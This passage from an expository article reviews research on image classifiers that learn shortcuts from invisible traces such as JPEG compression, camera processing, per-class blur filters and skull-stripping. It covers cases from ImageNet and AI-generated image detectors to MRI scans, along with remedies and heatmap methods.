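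The network could still learn less about the objects than it otherwise would. Two classes chosen at random have different settings about 95% of the time, and the network can then tell them apart by compression alone. ImageNet-1k contains roughly 120 dog breeds, but a network that detects the setting only has to distinguish a beagle by appearance from the five or so other breeds that share its setting. On an original test picture, the setting no longer helps, and the network has to distinguish the beagle from all the other breeds. This would explain why accuracy rose on one test set and fell on the other.

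In another version of the experiment, Stojnić and colleagues gave each of some classes a single setting for all its pictures and used random settings for the remaining classes. This seemed to have a stronger effect than a partial correlation in every class, probably because the classes with a single setting contained no conflict images. When p is 50%, almost half the pictures in each class have another class's setting, and training on them discourages the model from relying on compression.

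The researchers repeated the experiment with resizing instead of JPEG compression, using 13 degrees of resizing from a quarter to four times the original area. They also tested two vision transformers, a newer type of image network. In each case, a stronger correlation again made the networks more sensitive.

### Traces that nobody tied to the label

As the correlation between JPEG setting and class increased, the network's features also became better predictors of how much a picture had been resized, which company made the camera, and how wide the lens aperture was. The researchers had not tied any of these to the classes. The network seems to have learned to retain fine pixel detail in general rather than detect 22 particular JPEG settings.

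Stojnić and colleagues tested the features after each of ResNet50's five blocks of layers to find where in the network this happens. In every network they tested, the JPEG setting was already easy to identify after two blocks and easier still after the third. It then became harder to identify in the later blocks of a network trained on the original ImageNet, but kept becoming easier in a network trained with a strong JPEG correlation, and the same was true of resizing. Early layers therefore pick up fine detail in either case, and whether later layers discard it depends on the training data.

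Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed at the same high quality. A linear classifier identified the JPEG setting from this network's features 29.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a network trained on the original ImageNet and 16.7% for guessing. For resizing, the figures were 61.6%, 63.4% and 33.3%. The researchers had expected the generated pictures to be free of traces because no camera produced them. They suggest that the generator reproduces the traces that accompanied each subject in its training photographs. If so, processing every picture identically at the end does not produce a trace-free dataset. Alternatively, networks may retain some fine detail even when nothing in training rewards it.

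### Camera settings and captions

To study networks that learn from captions, as CLIP does, Stojnić and colleagues used Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web pictures. About 40 million of its files still include the camera settings. They clustered the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings differed clearly between some topics. For example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

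They then selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures each. In the first, a random sample, V was 0.255 between a picture's topic and its combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light). They raised V to 0.396 in the second set by keeping only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination, and lowered it to 0.166 in the third by evening out the topics within each combination. These figures can't be compared directly with those for ImageNet, because the categories are different and far more numerous.

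A ResNet50 trained to match pictures to captions was most easily distracted, and worst at recognising ImageNet classes, when its training set had the strongest correlation. The set with the weakest correlation gave the best class recognition and usually the least distraction. Tests of how well each trace could be identified from the features showed no clear pattern. Camera settings can also change a picture visibly (a wide aperture, for example, blurs the background), so these networks may have learned photographic style as well as invisible traces.

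### A blur filter for every class

The 1,000 classes shared only 22 settings, so the trace of a setting could not identify a class by itself, and a classifier still had to learn the concept. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) gave every class its own blur filter, so the filter alone identifies the class. They wanted to protect published pictures from companies that collect training data without permission, by making the pictures useless for training.

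For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, each filter takes a weighted sum over a 3×3 block of pixels. One randomly chosen weight is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. Unlike mild JPEG compression, the blur is visible, but people can still recognise the objects.

A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, reached 94.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures after training on unaltered pictures, but 18.5% after training on pictures in which each class was blurred with its own filter. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 12.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 80.7% to 9.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Loss of detail explains little of the drop, because a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures all blurred with the same filter still reached 90.5%.

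Sadasivan and colleagues then applied the filters to the test pictures. When each picture had the filter of its own class, accuracy was 99.9%. When each had the filter of the next class in the list, so that every test picture was a conflict image, accuracy was 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The network was classifying pictures by their filter and making almost no use of the object.

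A simplified case shows why a filter can be informative. If two classes consist of random signals that differ only in their averages, the best boundary between them is flat and depends only on those averages. Blurring a signal with a filter of weights (a, 1, a) gives neighbouring values a correlation of 2a/(1 + 2a²), which is 0.20 for a = 0.1 and 0.51 for a = 0.3. In a signal of 1,000 values, chance shifts the measured correlation by only about 0.03, so if each class is blurred with a different one of these filters, the classes are easy to tell apart whatever their averages. The best boundary is now curved because it also uses the correlation. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that, for any filter applied to one class, there is a filter for the other that makes the best classifier for the blurred data less accurate on clean data. The averages alone leave some signals in this model ambiguous,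 so a classifier can lower its loss by also using the correlation.

Pretraining on ordinary photographs offered only limited protection. A pretrained network that was trained further on the blurred CIFAR-10 pictures had 42.4% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 94.2% when the further training used clean ones. Retraining only the last layer on the blurred pictures gave 48.2%.

Clean training pictures helped much more. With 80% of the training set blurred and 20% clean, accuracy on clean test pictures was 85.6%. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.3%, so the blurred pictures added little. But this test can't show that the network had stopped using the filters. It might recognise objects in clean pictures and still rely on the filter whenever there is one, and only test pictures with mismatched filters would reveal that.

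### Sharpening away the class filters

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried random blurring and greyscale conversion during training, but neither restored accuracy. Accuracy was 20.1% with greyscale and at most 13.4% with random blurring. The random blur is applied on top of the class filter, so part of the difference between the classes remains.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, instead sharpened each training picture with slightly different random weights, so that pictures of one class no longer shared exactly the same pattern. Then they applied the cosine transform used in JPEG, but to the whole picture at once, and kept only the lowest frequencies. For CIFAR-10, they kept the lowest 30% in each direction, or roughly a tenth of all the frequency coefficients. The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures after different treatments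 of the training data.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.3% | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Blurred by class | 23.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Blurred, then sharpened at random | 29.0% | 27.3% | 6.3% |
| Blurred, then filtered by frequency | 37.5% | 21.1% | 40.8% |
| Blurred, then both | 78.5% | 53.3% | 43.1% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the treatments work far better together than separately. On the ImageNet images, frequency filtering accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The last four rows use the same objects and labels, so the labels gave the network no new information. Weakening the trace still changed which rule it learned, as in the linear dog example. Accuracy remains lower than with clean training, probably partly because the frequency filter also removes useful detail.

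Kim and Sandoval-Segura also repeated the test with mismatched filters on a network trained without these treatments. It classified 93.2% of test pictures correctly when they had the correct class's filter, 6.4% when they had the next class's filter, and 14.9% when the filter was random. The shortcut therefore appears in more than one team's training run.

### An explanation that points to the bird

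Some networks are designed to show the reasons for their answers, which might help expose a shortcut. ProtoPNet, for example, stores prototypes, small patches of training pictures such as a bird's head. It classifies a new picture by how similar its parts are to these prototypes, and shows the user the best matches. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these explanations would reveal a reliance on compression.

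They took pictures of 200 bird species and compressed all those of 100 randomly chosen species at JPEG quality 20, much stronger compression than any in the 22-setting experiment. They then trained ProtoPNets built on three different image networks. The last column of the table shows a remedy, in which every training picture, whatever its species, had a 50% chance of being compressed each time it was used.

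| Underlying network | Test pictures compressed as in training | Original test pictures | Original test pictures, after random compression in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The first two columns differ only for the 100 compressed species, since the other species' pictures are the same in both tests. The overall drop of 31 to 36 points therefore means that accuracy on the compressed species fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. Yet a user who looked at the explanations for compressed test pictures would have seen sensible matches, such as a bird's head matched to the head of a training bird. When the researchers removed the compression, the similarity scores for the same prototypes fell sharply, although the birds looked the same. The explanations showed where in the picture the network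 had found a match, but not that the match depended on compression.

With random compression in training, accuracy was about the same on compressed and uncompressed test pictures, and the similarity scores became steadier. Hoffmann and colleagues note that some of the erratic behaviour remained.

### Reducing reliance on traces

Random compression only works against a trace that the engineers have thought of. Stojnić and colleagues tested more general measures on networks trained on the original ImageNet-1k, without any added correlation. One was augmentation, which randomly changes the training pictures each time the network trains on them. Their standard training already included some augmentation, and removing any of the usual changes commonly made the network more sensitive to traces. Adding blur reduced the effect of processing traces but did little about camera traces. Blur combined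 with random colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale reduced both considerably.

The other measure is a correction for already trained networks. The researchers leave the network unchanged and add one linear layer that transforms its features. They train a classifier to identify the JPEG setting from the transformed features, then adjust the new layer until the classifier no longer can, and repeat the two steps ten times. The adjustment also penalises large departures from the original features and pushes apart the features of pictures that share a JPEG setting.

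The next table gives the results for a ResNet50. The first three rows show how often a linear classifier could identify each trace from the features, the next three show distraction in percentage points, and the last shows how often the features led to the correct class.

| | Guessing | Standard training | With augmentation | With linear correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
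| Resizing identified | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera maker identified | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG | | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Correct class | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The linear correction was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type, which fits the earlier finding that networks retain fine detail in general. Neither measure removes the traces completely. Using both lowered this network's accuracy by 1.7 points, but in the large pretrained networks the researchers also tested, the correction left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher.

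Ramos and colleagues had earlier trained a caption-matching network with and without the same three augmentations. The augmentations greatly reduced both the processing traces in its features and their influence on its answers. But a lack of augmentation can't fully explain sensitivity, because SigLIP, another caption-matching network, encodes relatively little about JPEG compression even though its developers did not use strong augmentation.

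If networks rely on traces as shortcuts, reducing that reliance should improve their accuracy under a distribution shift. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on the standard test sets ImageNet-C (photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar damage), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings). With the extra augmentation, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. These gains are weak evidence about traces, because training on blurred and colourless pictures would probably help with damaged photographs and drawings anyway.

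The linear correction is a better test because the researchers trained it only on recompressed photographs. It improved accuracy on these test sets for many of the pretrained networks, with the largest gains for those that had been most sensitive to traces. It sometimes lowered accuracy for some of the less sensitive networks, such as DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions.

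## Datasets in which format, camera or preprocessing revealed the label

In the ImageNet experiments, researchers created the correlations on purpose. In the next three cases, the link between processing and label came from ordinary choices about files, phones and software, and researchers noticed it only by examining the data or the trained networks.

### Photographs in one format, generated images in another

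A detector of AI-generated images classifies each image as "real" or "generated". Its developers usually take the real photographs from existing collections, where nearly all files are JPEGs, and save the images they generate as lossless PNGs. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this difference in all six datasets they examined. In one, the creators had re-saved the photographs as PNGs, which removes the difference in file format but leaves JPEG traces in the pixels. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also describes the imbalance and warns that it may significantly alter the results of any detector trained and tested on such data.

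Grommelt and colleagues studied GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs, most of them saved at JPEG quality 96, with uncompressed images from eight generators. Every photograph has been through JPEG compression and no generated image has, so compression never conflicts with the label. The only possible exceptions are images from generators that have learned to imitate JPEG traces from their training photographs, as some have.

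The usual test on GenImage is to train a detector on one generator's images and see whether it recognises images from the other seven. A ResNet50 was nearly perfect on the generator it had trained on and poor on many of the others. The difference in format is the same for all eight generators, so a detector that relied on format alone would have done equally well on all of them. The network must therefore have used other cues too.

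To test whether the detectors used format, Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the test images. Even mild compression reduced accuracy, because the detectors classified more of the generated images as real. But compression might have caused this by damaging the traces that generators leave, so the researchers also tested real photographs, which have no such traces. They took uncompressed photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection and compressed them to different degrees. The table shows how often a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified these photographs as real.

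| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 99.95% | 100% |

Compression adds no evidence that a person was in front of a camera, so the detector must have learned to associate JPEG traces with the label "real". That was only part of its rule, because a detector relying solely on JPEG traces would have labelled all the uncompressed photographs "generated", and this one correctly labelled four-fifths of them "real".

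Image size was another cue. Each generator produces images of a fixed size, from 128 by 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024 by 1024 for Midjourney, while many of the ImageNet photographs are around 450 pixels across. Resizing them all to 224 by 224 for the ResNet50 leaves different traces in the photographs and the generated images. When Grommelt and colleagues arranged the eight generators by image size, they found that detectors tended to transfer best between generators with similar image sizes.

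They then tested the detectors on photographs of many sizes. They used new detectors trained without the JPEG difference, because the original ones classified almost every JPEG photograph correctly, leaving too few errors to compare. The new detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. For example, a detector trained on BigGAN images correctly classified most photographs except very small ones. Some sizes had few photographs, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any single size.

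Removing the differences in format and size from the training data increased accuracy on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points for both the ResNet50 and a transformer, Swin-T. It also made the detectors much less sensitive to compression. This suggests that they had been relying on format and size instead of the generators' own traces. A simple way to even out the format is to compress the generated images at a quality close to that of the photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) did this for a sample of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated GenImage pictures.

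### What the label "generated" should mean

In the dog dataset, people can see the concept but not the trace. When a generated image looks exactly like a photograph, however, the legitimate evidence that it was generated is also a faint pattern in the pixels. Many generators build an image by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, which can leave periodic patterns somewhat like those in a resized photograph. Blurring the training pictures made the ImageNet networks rely less on processing traces, but it would also remove the evidence that a detector of generated images needs.

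Engineers therefore have to decide which low-level traces belong to the concept. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, propose that an image should count as fake if and only if it contains artifacts introduced by the generator, so nothing a detector learns about real photographs should affect its answer. The detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* instead uses a statistical model of real photographs and flags images that fit the model badly. The two approaches can disagree about a photograph in which software has replaced part of the background, because most of the picture is still an ordinary photograph. A training set of wholly real and wholly generated images contains no such cases, so its labels fit both definitions.

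Rajan and Lee's main example of a misleading trace comes from LSUN, a large collection of photographs. Its creators compressed the pictures with WEBP, another format that discards detail, and then saved them as PNGs. Two earlier detectors, known as Corvi and Rajan after their developers, were trained on real photographs from LSUN and a second collection, COCO. Their training data included real images with and without WEBP compression, but no fake images with it.

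| | WEBP traces | No WEBP traces |
|---|---|---|
| Real | LSUN photographs | COCO photographs |
| Generated | none | all generated images |

The COCO photographs are real but have no WEBP traces, so they are conflict images for the rule that only WEBP pictures are real. To fit their labels, a detector has to learn some other difference between COCO photographs and generated images. But it can still learn that a picture with WEBP traces is always real, because no generated image in the training data has them. In the dog dataset with 100 conflict images, the trace multiplied the odds of "dog" by 99. Here the training data put no upper limit on how much WEBP traces can multiply the odds of "real".

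To confirm the cause, Rajan and Lee trained one detector with the LSUN pictures and one without. They tested both on 500 real photographs and 500 generated images, applying WEBP compression only to the generated ones. As compression increased, the detector trained with LSUN became much worse at separating the two groups. Leaving out LSUN reduced the problem, but only someone who knows how the creators of LSUN stored their files can use that remedy.

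Their more general remedy uses the structure of the network's last layer, which computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The features h are never negative, and a positive score means "generated", so a feature with a negative weight can only lower the score towards "real". Suppose an image has generator artifacts that add 4 to the score, compression traces that subtract 5, and a constant b of −1. The score is −2, so the detector labels the image real even though it detected the artifacts. Rajan and Lee keep the trained network but retrain its last layer, setting any weight that becomes negative to zero. If the other numbers in the example stayed the same, the compression traces would subtract nothing and the score would be 3.

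The retrained detectors were much less sensitive to WEBP compression, and a test of the Corvi detector found the same for shrinking. The researchers had used no information about either kind of processing. The retrained detectors also did better on images without added processing. The next table gives average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 100. A random ranking scores about 33 on the first two test sets, where roughly a third of the images are generated, and about 5 on the last.

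| Test images | Corvi | Corvi, retrained | Rajan | Rajan, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the generator FLUX | 57.3 | 99.3 | 80.6 | 90.5 |
| From the generator aMUSEd | 89.2 | 99.8 | 87.2 | 98.1 |
| Photographs with software-generated areas (the 50% group) | 6.1 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 99.7 |

Rajan and Lee attribute the FLUX result to the quality of the generators. The Corvi detector was trained on images from an older generator that reproduces fine details, such as lettering, poorly, so it may have learned that fine detail means "real". FLUX reproduces such details well. When the researchers passed the same 3,000 photographs through the image-decoding parts of both generators, the features that the detector associated with real pictures were often stronger in the FLUX versions. This cue, which is unrelated to file formats, was a true difference between photographs and generated images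 when the developers collected the data, but stopped being one when generators improved.

The method doesn't remove misleading features that count as evidence that an image is generated. For example, enlarging a real photograph still makes the retrained Corvi detector more likely to call it generated. A network can also turn the absence of a "real" feature into a "generated" feature in its earlier layers, where the restriction on weights doesn't apply. Rajan and Lee suspect that this is why accuracy on real images fell when they trained a whole network under the restriction.

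### A reproduction that changed one side of the data

The Rajan detector is designed to avoid accidental differences between the classes. Its developers passed each real photograph through a generator's encoder and decoder and used the result as the generated example. The two images in each pair show the same scene, so they differ in little except the generator's traces, provided that both go through the same processing afterwards.

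*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) compared two models trained to tell real photographs from reconstructions of them. The first was trained on the photographs and their reconstructions, and the second on JPEG-compressed photographs and the same reconstructions, left uncompressed. The first model recognised 92.1% of uncompressed photographs as real, while the second recognised only 26.6%. On compressed photographs, the second model was right 83.1% of the time. Duan concludes that the second model relied entirely on JPEG traces.

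"Completely" is somewhat too strong, since a detector that used only the presence of JPEG traces would score close to 0% on uncompressed photographs and close to 100% on compressed ones. The second model usually called compressed generated images real, but this is weak evidence of which rule it had learned, because the first model did the same and compression damages the generator's traces. The fall from 92.1% to 26.6% is better evidence, because both tests used the same uncompressed photographs.

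Duan also surveyed seven papers on detecting generated images. For four of them, other people had obtained results different from the published ones, and in three of those cases discussion with the original researchers clarified the cause or produced a solution. For the Rajan detector, one cause was that people had preprocessed the dataset differently. If a paper leaves out a preprocessing step, someone who follows it carefully may still train a detector that learns a different correlation.

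### Two manufacturers and two sets of phones

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) describes an industrial project to tell apart shampoo bottles from two manufacturers by the batch code printed underneath. Different industrial printers leave tiny differences in the dots, which even trained experts find hard to see. In the training data, one set of cameras took all the photographs of one manufacturer's bottles, and a different set took all those of the other's. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy by identifying the camera.

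To study the problem, Jackson and colleagues collected 3,090 new pictures. Four people photographed bottles from both manufacturers with each of five phones, in the same room and under controlled lighting. The researchers could then recreate the bias by leaving out some combinations of phone and manufacturer. They trained five networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on three versions of the data. The first included pictures of both manufacturers' bottles from every phone, and the second included only those from the iPhone and Samsung. In the third, one manufacturer's bottles appeared only in iPhone and Samsung pictures, and the other's only in Huawei and Redmi pictures. The test set was the same for all three and had no correlation between phone and manufacturer.

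| Network | All phones, both manufacturers | Two phones, both manufacturers | Separate phones for each manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet101 | 96.9% | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 51.8% |
| AlexNet | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.3% |
| VGG16 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 55.6% |

The versions in the last two columns each contain four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer, so they should have about the same number of training pictures. The version with separate phones uses four phones instead of two, but networks trained on it guessed almost at random. Networks trained on the two-phone version did well even on pictures from the other three phones. Collecting pictures with more cameras would not have fixed the original project unless each camera had photographed both manufacturers' bottles.

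The individual predictions confirm that the networks had learned to identify phones. After training with separate phones for each manufacturer, ResNet34 assigned every iPhone and Samsung test picture to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second. It was right on 54% of the pictures from a fifth phone, a Vivo that was not used in training.

People can barely see the patterns in either task, so it isn't obvious in advance which one a network would learn. When Jackson and colleagues trained a ResNet34 on each task separately, it learned the phone task faster than the manufacturer task. They suggest that a network able to lower its loss with either rule will tend towards the one it learns faster. This fits the results, but the tasks also differ in their number of classes, so learning speed is only a rough guide to which rule is simpler.

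### Finding out what identified the phone

Jackson and colleagues had no record of how each phone processed its pictures, so they worked by elimination. They removed one kind of information from the pictures, trained networks again to recognise the phones, and checked whether the networks were still accurate.

Colour was the first suspected cue, because phones adjust it differently. But after random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training, three of the five networks still identified the phone more than 99% of the time. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 76.8% and VGG16's to 88.3%. Greyscale pictures gave similar results.

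Lens distortion could also have revealed the phone by slightly shifting the printed dots. To test this, the researchers converted each picture to pure black and white, which keeps the positions of the dots but removes texture and colour. Phone recognition fell close to the 20% expected from guessing for most networks, though VGG16 still reached 38.4%. The conversion helped to identify the trace but could not have served as a remedy, because it also destroyed the intended evidence, reducing accuracy on the manufacturers to between 48.9% and 61.6%.

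They then trained networks on random 32-by-32-pixel squares, each about a thousandth of a picture. Accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 94.8%, and on average it was the same in every part of the picture. A faint texture covering the whole image would explain this. Networks trained only on the left halves of pictures recognised the phone in the right halves between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time. This counts against one possible source of the texture, the slight differences in light sensitivity between the sensor's pixels, because that pattern doesn't repeat from one side of the sensor to the other.

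The most likely remaining cause is the processing inside each phone, such as sharpening and compression. Jackson and colleagues don't consider this proven, because proof would require full knowledge of the cameras.

### Brain scans without the skull

In the first two cases, the classes went through different processing. In the third, every picture received the same processing, but its result depended on the class.

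*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans of the head. Before training, researchers often skull-strip the scans, using a program that estimates which parts are brain and makes everything else black. This creates a sharp edge around the brain. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the shape of that edge can provide information about the diagnosis.

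The researchers took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 people without the disease from a widely used public research database. They matched the groups by age and sex and selected scans made with similar settings. They kept all scans of one person in the same part of the data, so a network could not score well on the test by recognising someone from training. A program warped each brain image towards a standard shape, which reduces differences in size and shape but doesn't fully remove the effects of shrinkage.

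The researchers prepared eight versions of every scan. Four showed the whole head and four only the brain. In each set, one version kept the original grey values and the other three were black and white, with points brighter than a threshold turned white and the rest black. The lowest threshold leaves most of the brain white, so little more than its outline remains. Higher thresholds also show the fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained a small network 30 times on each version, using ten divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. The table shows average test accuracy.

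| Version of the scan | Whole head | Brain only |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The 62.5% is the average of the figures for patients and for healthy people; the others are the reported accuracies.

Removing all the grey values from the brain-only scans lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. The networks could therefore classify almost as well from shape alone, without the texture of the brain tissue or the contrast between its grey and white matter. Tinauer and colleagues also found few statistically significant differences between networks trained on the original brain-only version and those trained on the black-and-white ones. However, each test set had only about 300 scans, so the comparison could easily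 have missed a real difference of a few points.

With the skull left in, accuracy on the original grey values was 10.5 points lower. The whole-head scans contain the same brains, so the drop wasn't due to a loss of information that only skull-stripping can supply. The high-threshold version contains less information than the whole-head scans it came from, yet accuracy on it was almost seven points higher. The network was evidently better at using sharp edges than gradual changes in brightness, whether the edges came from skull-stripping or a threshold. The researchers had also adjusted the network's design to suit brain-only scans, which may have put the other versions at a disadvantage.

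Heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer, supported the same conclusion. For networks trained on brain-only scans, they were brightest along the edge of the brain. The researchers calculated how strongly the heatmaps for the other versions correlated with those for the brain-only grey version. The correlations were 0.51 to 0.58 for the brain-only black-and-white versions, compared with 0.13 for the whole-head grey version. The low-threshold version, which consists of little more than the brain's outline, had the highest correlation.

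Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, but the outline carries some real diagnostic information. Doctors use brain volume, especially shrinkage of the hippocampus, to help diagnose dementia. Shrinkage doesn't always match the diagnosis, since some patients have little and some healthy old people have a lot, which may be one reason no network did much better than 80%. Whether the outline is a shortcut depends on the concept the classifier is meant to learn. It is legitimate evidence for detecting the effects of established disease, but would probably be of little use for finding Alzheimer's before the brain has visibly shrunk.

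The outline also reflects both the actual surface of the brain and any errors that the skull-stripping program makes more often on shrunken brains, and these experiments don't separate the two. Researchers could try to separate them with conflict images, for example by cutting out a patient's brain along the outline of a healthy brain, and a healthy brain along the outline of a patient's, then checking whether the network's label followed the brain or the outline.

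### What heatmaps show and what they miss

Researchers often call a network with a hidden shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) describe ways to find such shortcuts in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They also note that whether a feature counts as a shortcut often depends on expert knowledge and on how people expect the model to behave, as the brain scans illustrate.

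Tinauer and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts with the network's score for its answer and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the values that produced it. The version used for the brain scans counts only positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to its value, the first input receives three-quarters of the relevance, or 0.6, the second receives 0.2 and the third receives nothing. Repeating this down to the first layer gives every pixel a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

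Heatmaps work well for finding a cue that is in one place. Tinauer and colleagues mention an earlier network that identified horses by a watermark on the photographs. A heatmap of such a picture is bright on the watermark and not on the horse. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe heatmaps of networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks often relied on areas outside the lungs, sometimes outside the body, or on text printed on the image.

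Each heatmap shows what influenced one answer, so a person would have to look at thousands to find a cue that affects only some of the pictures. Spectral relevance analysis, which Anders and colleagues extended to large datasets, uses a program to group similar heatmaps first. If the heatmaps for many horse pictures highlight the same corner, the program groups them together, and a person needs to look at only a few. Researchers can then add the artifact they identified to pictures of every class and continue training, so that it no longer predicts the label. Random compression had the same effect for the bird classifiers.

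A trace that covers the whole picture is much harder to find with a heatmap. The texture that identified each phone was equally informative everywhere, so the relevance may be spread thinly over the picture. It may also fall on the object, as it did for the birds, because the trace is there too.

The way researchers display heatmaps can also hide such a trace. Tinauer and colleagues showed only the brightest points that together made up 40% of the relevance. This makes the maps easier to read, but if a faint texture received 60% of the relevance and the outline of the brain 40%, a map drawn this way would show only the outline. The black-and-white scans are therefore important evidence in their study, because they show without any heatmap that shape is enough.

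Jackson and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two networks on the same picture. They calculated a tiny change to the pixels that would make each network predict a different manufacturer. The changes were concentrated on the batch code and other visible features of the bottle for the network trained on balanced data, but formed pink and green bands across flat, empty areas for the one trained with separate phones.

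Another approach is to remove the object and see whether a network can still predict the label. Erukude and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the background of each picture in Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset. The squares looked blank and contained no part of a face, but a network trained on them identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. For similar squares from Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

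A network trained on the full pictures might still ignore this background signal. The method also needs a part of the picture that should be irrelevant, and many medical scans have no such part. For those scans, Erukude and colleagues propose applying filters and mathematical transforms to the whole picture, because these affect the visible content and the background signal differently.

### Telling datasets apart without the fine detail

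*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) provides evidence that a network can tell where a picture came from without using compression or camera traces. Liu and He trained networks to identify which of three large collections of web pictures, YFCC, CC and DataComp, a picture belonged to. With a million training pictures from each collection, a network was right on 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could look through the training pictures for as long as they liked.

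Liu and He suspected that low-level signatures such as JPEG artifacts revealed the label. To test this, they altered all the training and test images in ways that should disrupt such signatures, then trained new networks.

| Alteration | Milder | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Added noise | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Blur | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| Reduced resolution (64 or 32 pixels across) | 78.4% | 68.4% |

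Even at 32 by 32 pixels, where little of the original compression pattern can remain, the networks did far better than the volunteers had with the unaltered pictures. The collections also differ in what they show. Volunteers mentioned, for example, people and scenery in YFCC and products on white backgrounds in DataComp. Networks trained to tell the collections apart also learned something about objects. A linear classifier using one such network's features chose the correct one of 1,000 classes for ImageNet pictures 27.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% using features from a network with random weights.

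The pictures' origins mattered too. Of the 20 possible groups of three collections from the six, CC, DataComp and LAION were the hardest to tell apart, with an accuracy of 62.8%. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages. As a check, Liu and He split one collection into three at random. Networks could memorise small training sets from these parts, but did no better than guessing on new pictures.

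The networks in the table learned from altered pictures, so their accuracy shows that the remaining information is enough to identify a collection, but not what the original network used when the compression traces were still available. In the camera study, for example, the networks identified the phones even though they could have learned the intended differences between batch codes, as they did with balanced data. A more direct test would be to recompress pictures with another collection's settings and see whether the original network's answers changed. Liu and He say the concrete form of the bias their networks picked up remains largely unclear.

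## Classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

A detector of generated images has to rely on patterns too faint for people to see, and nobody considers that a mistake. It might not be a mistake for a dog classifier either. If photographs of dogs share a faint pattern that comes from the animals, a classifier that uses it has learned something true about dogs that people overlook. The best-known evidence that ordinary photographs contain such patterns comes from a 2019 study of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer.

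### Training on labels that look wrong

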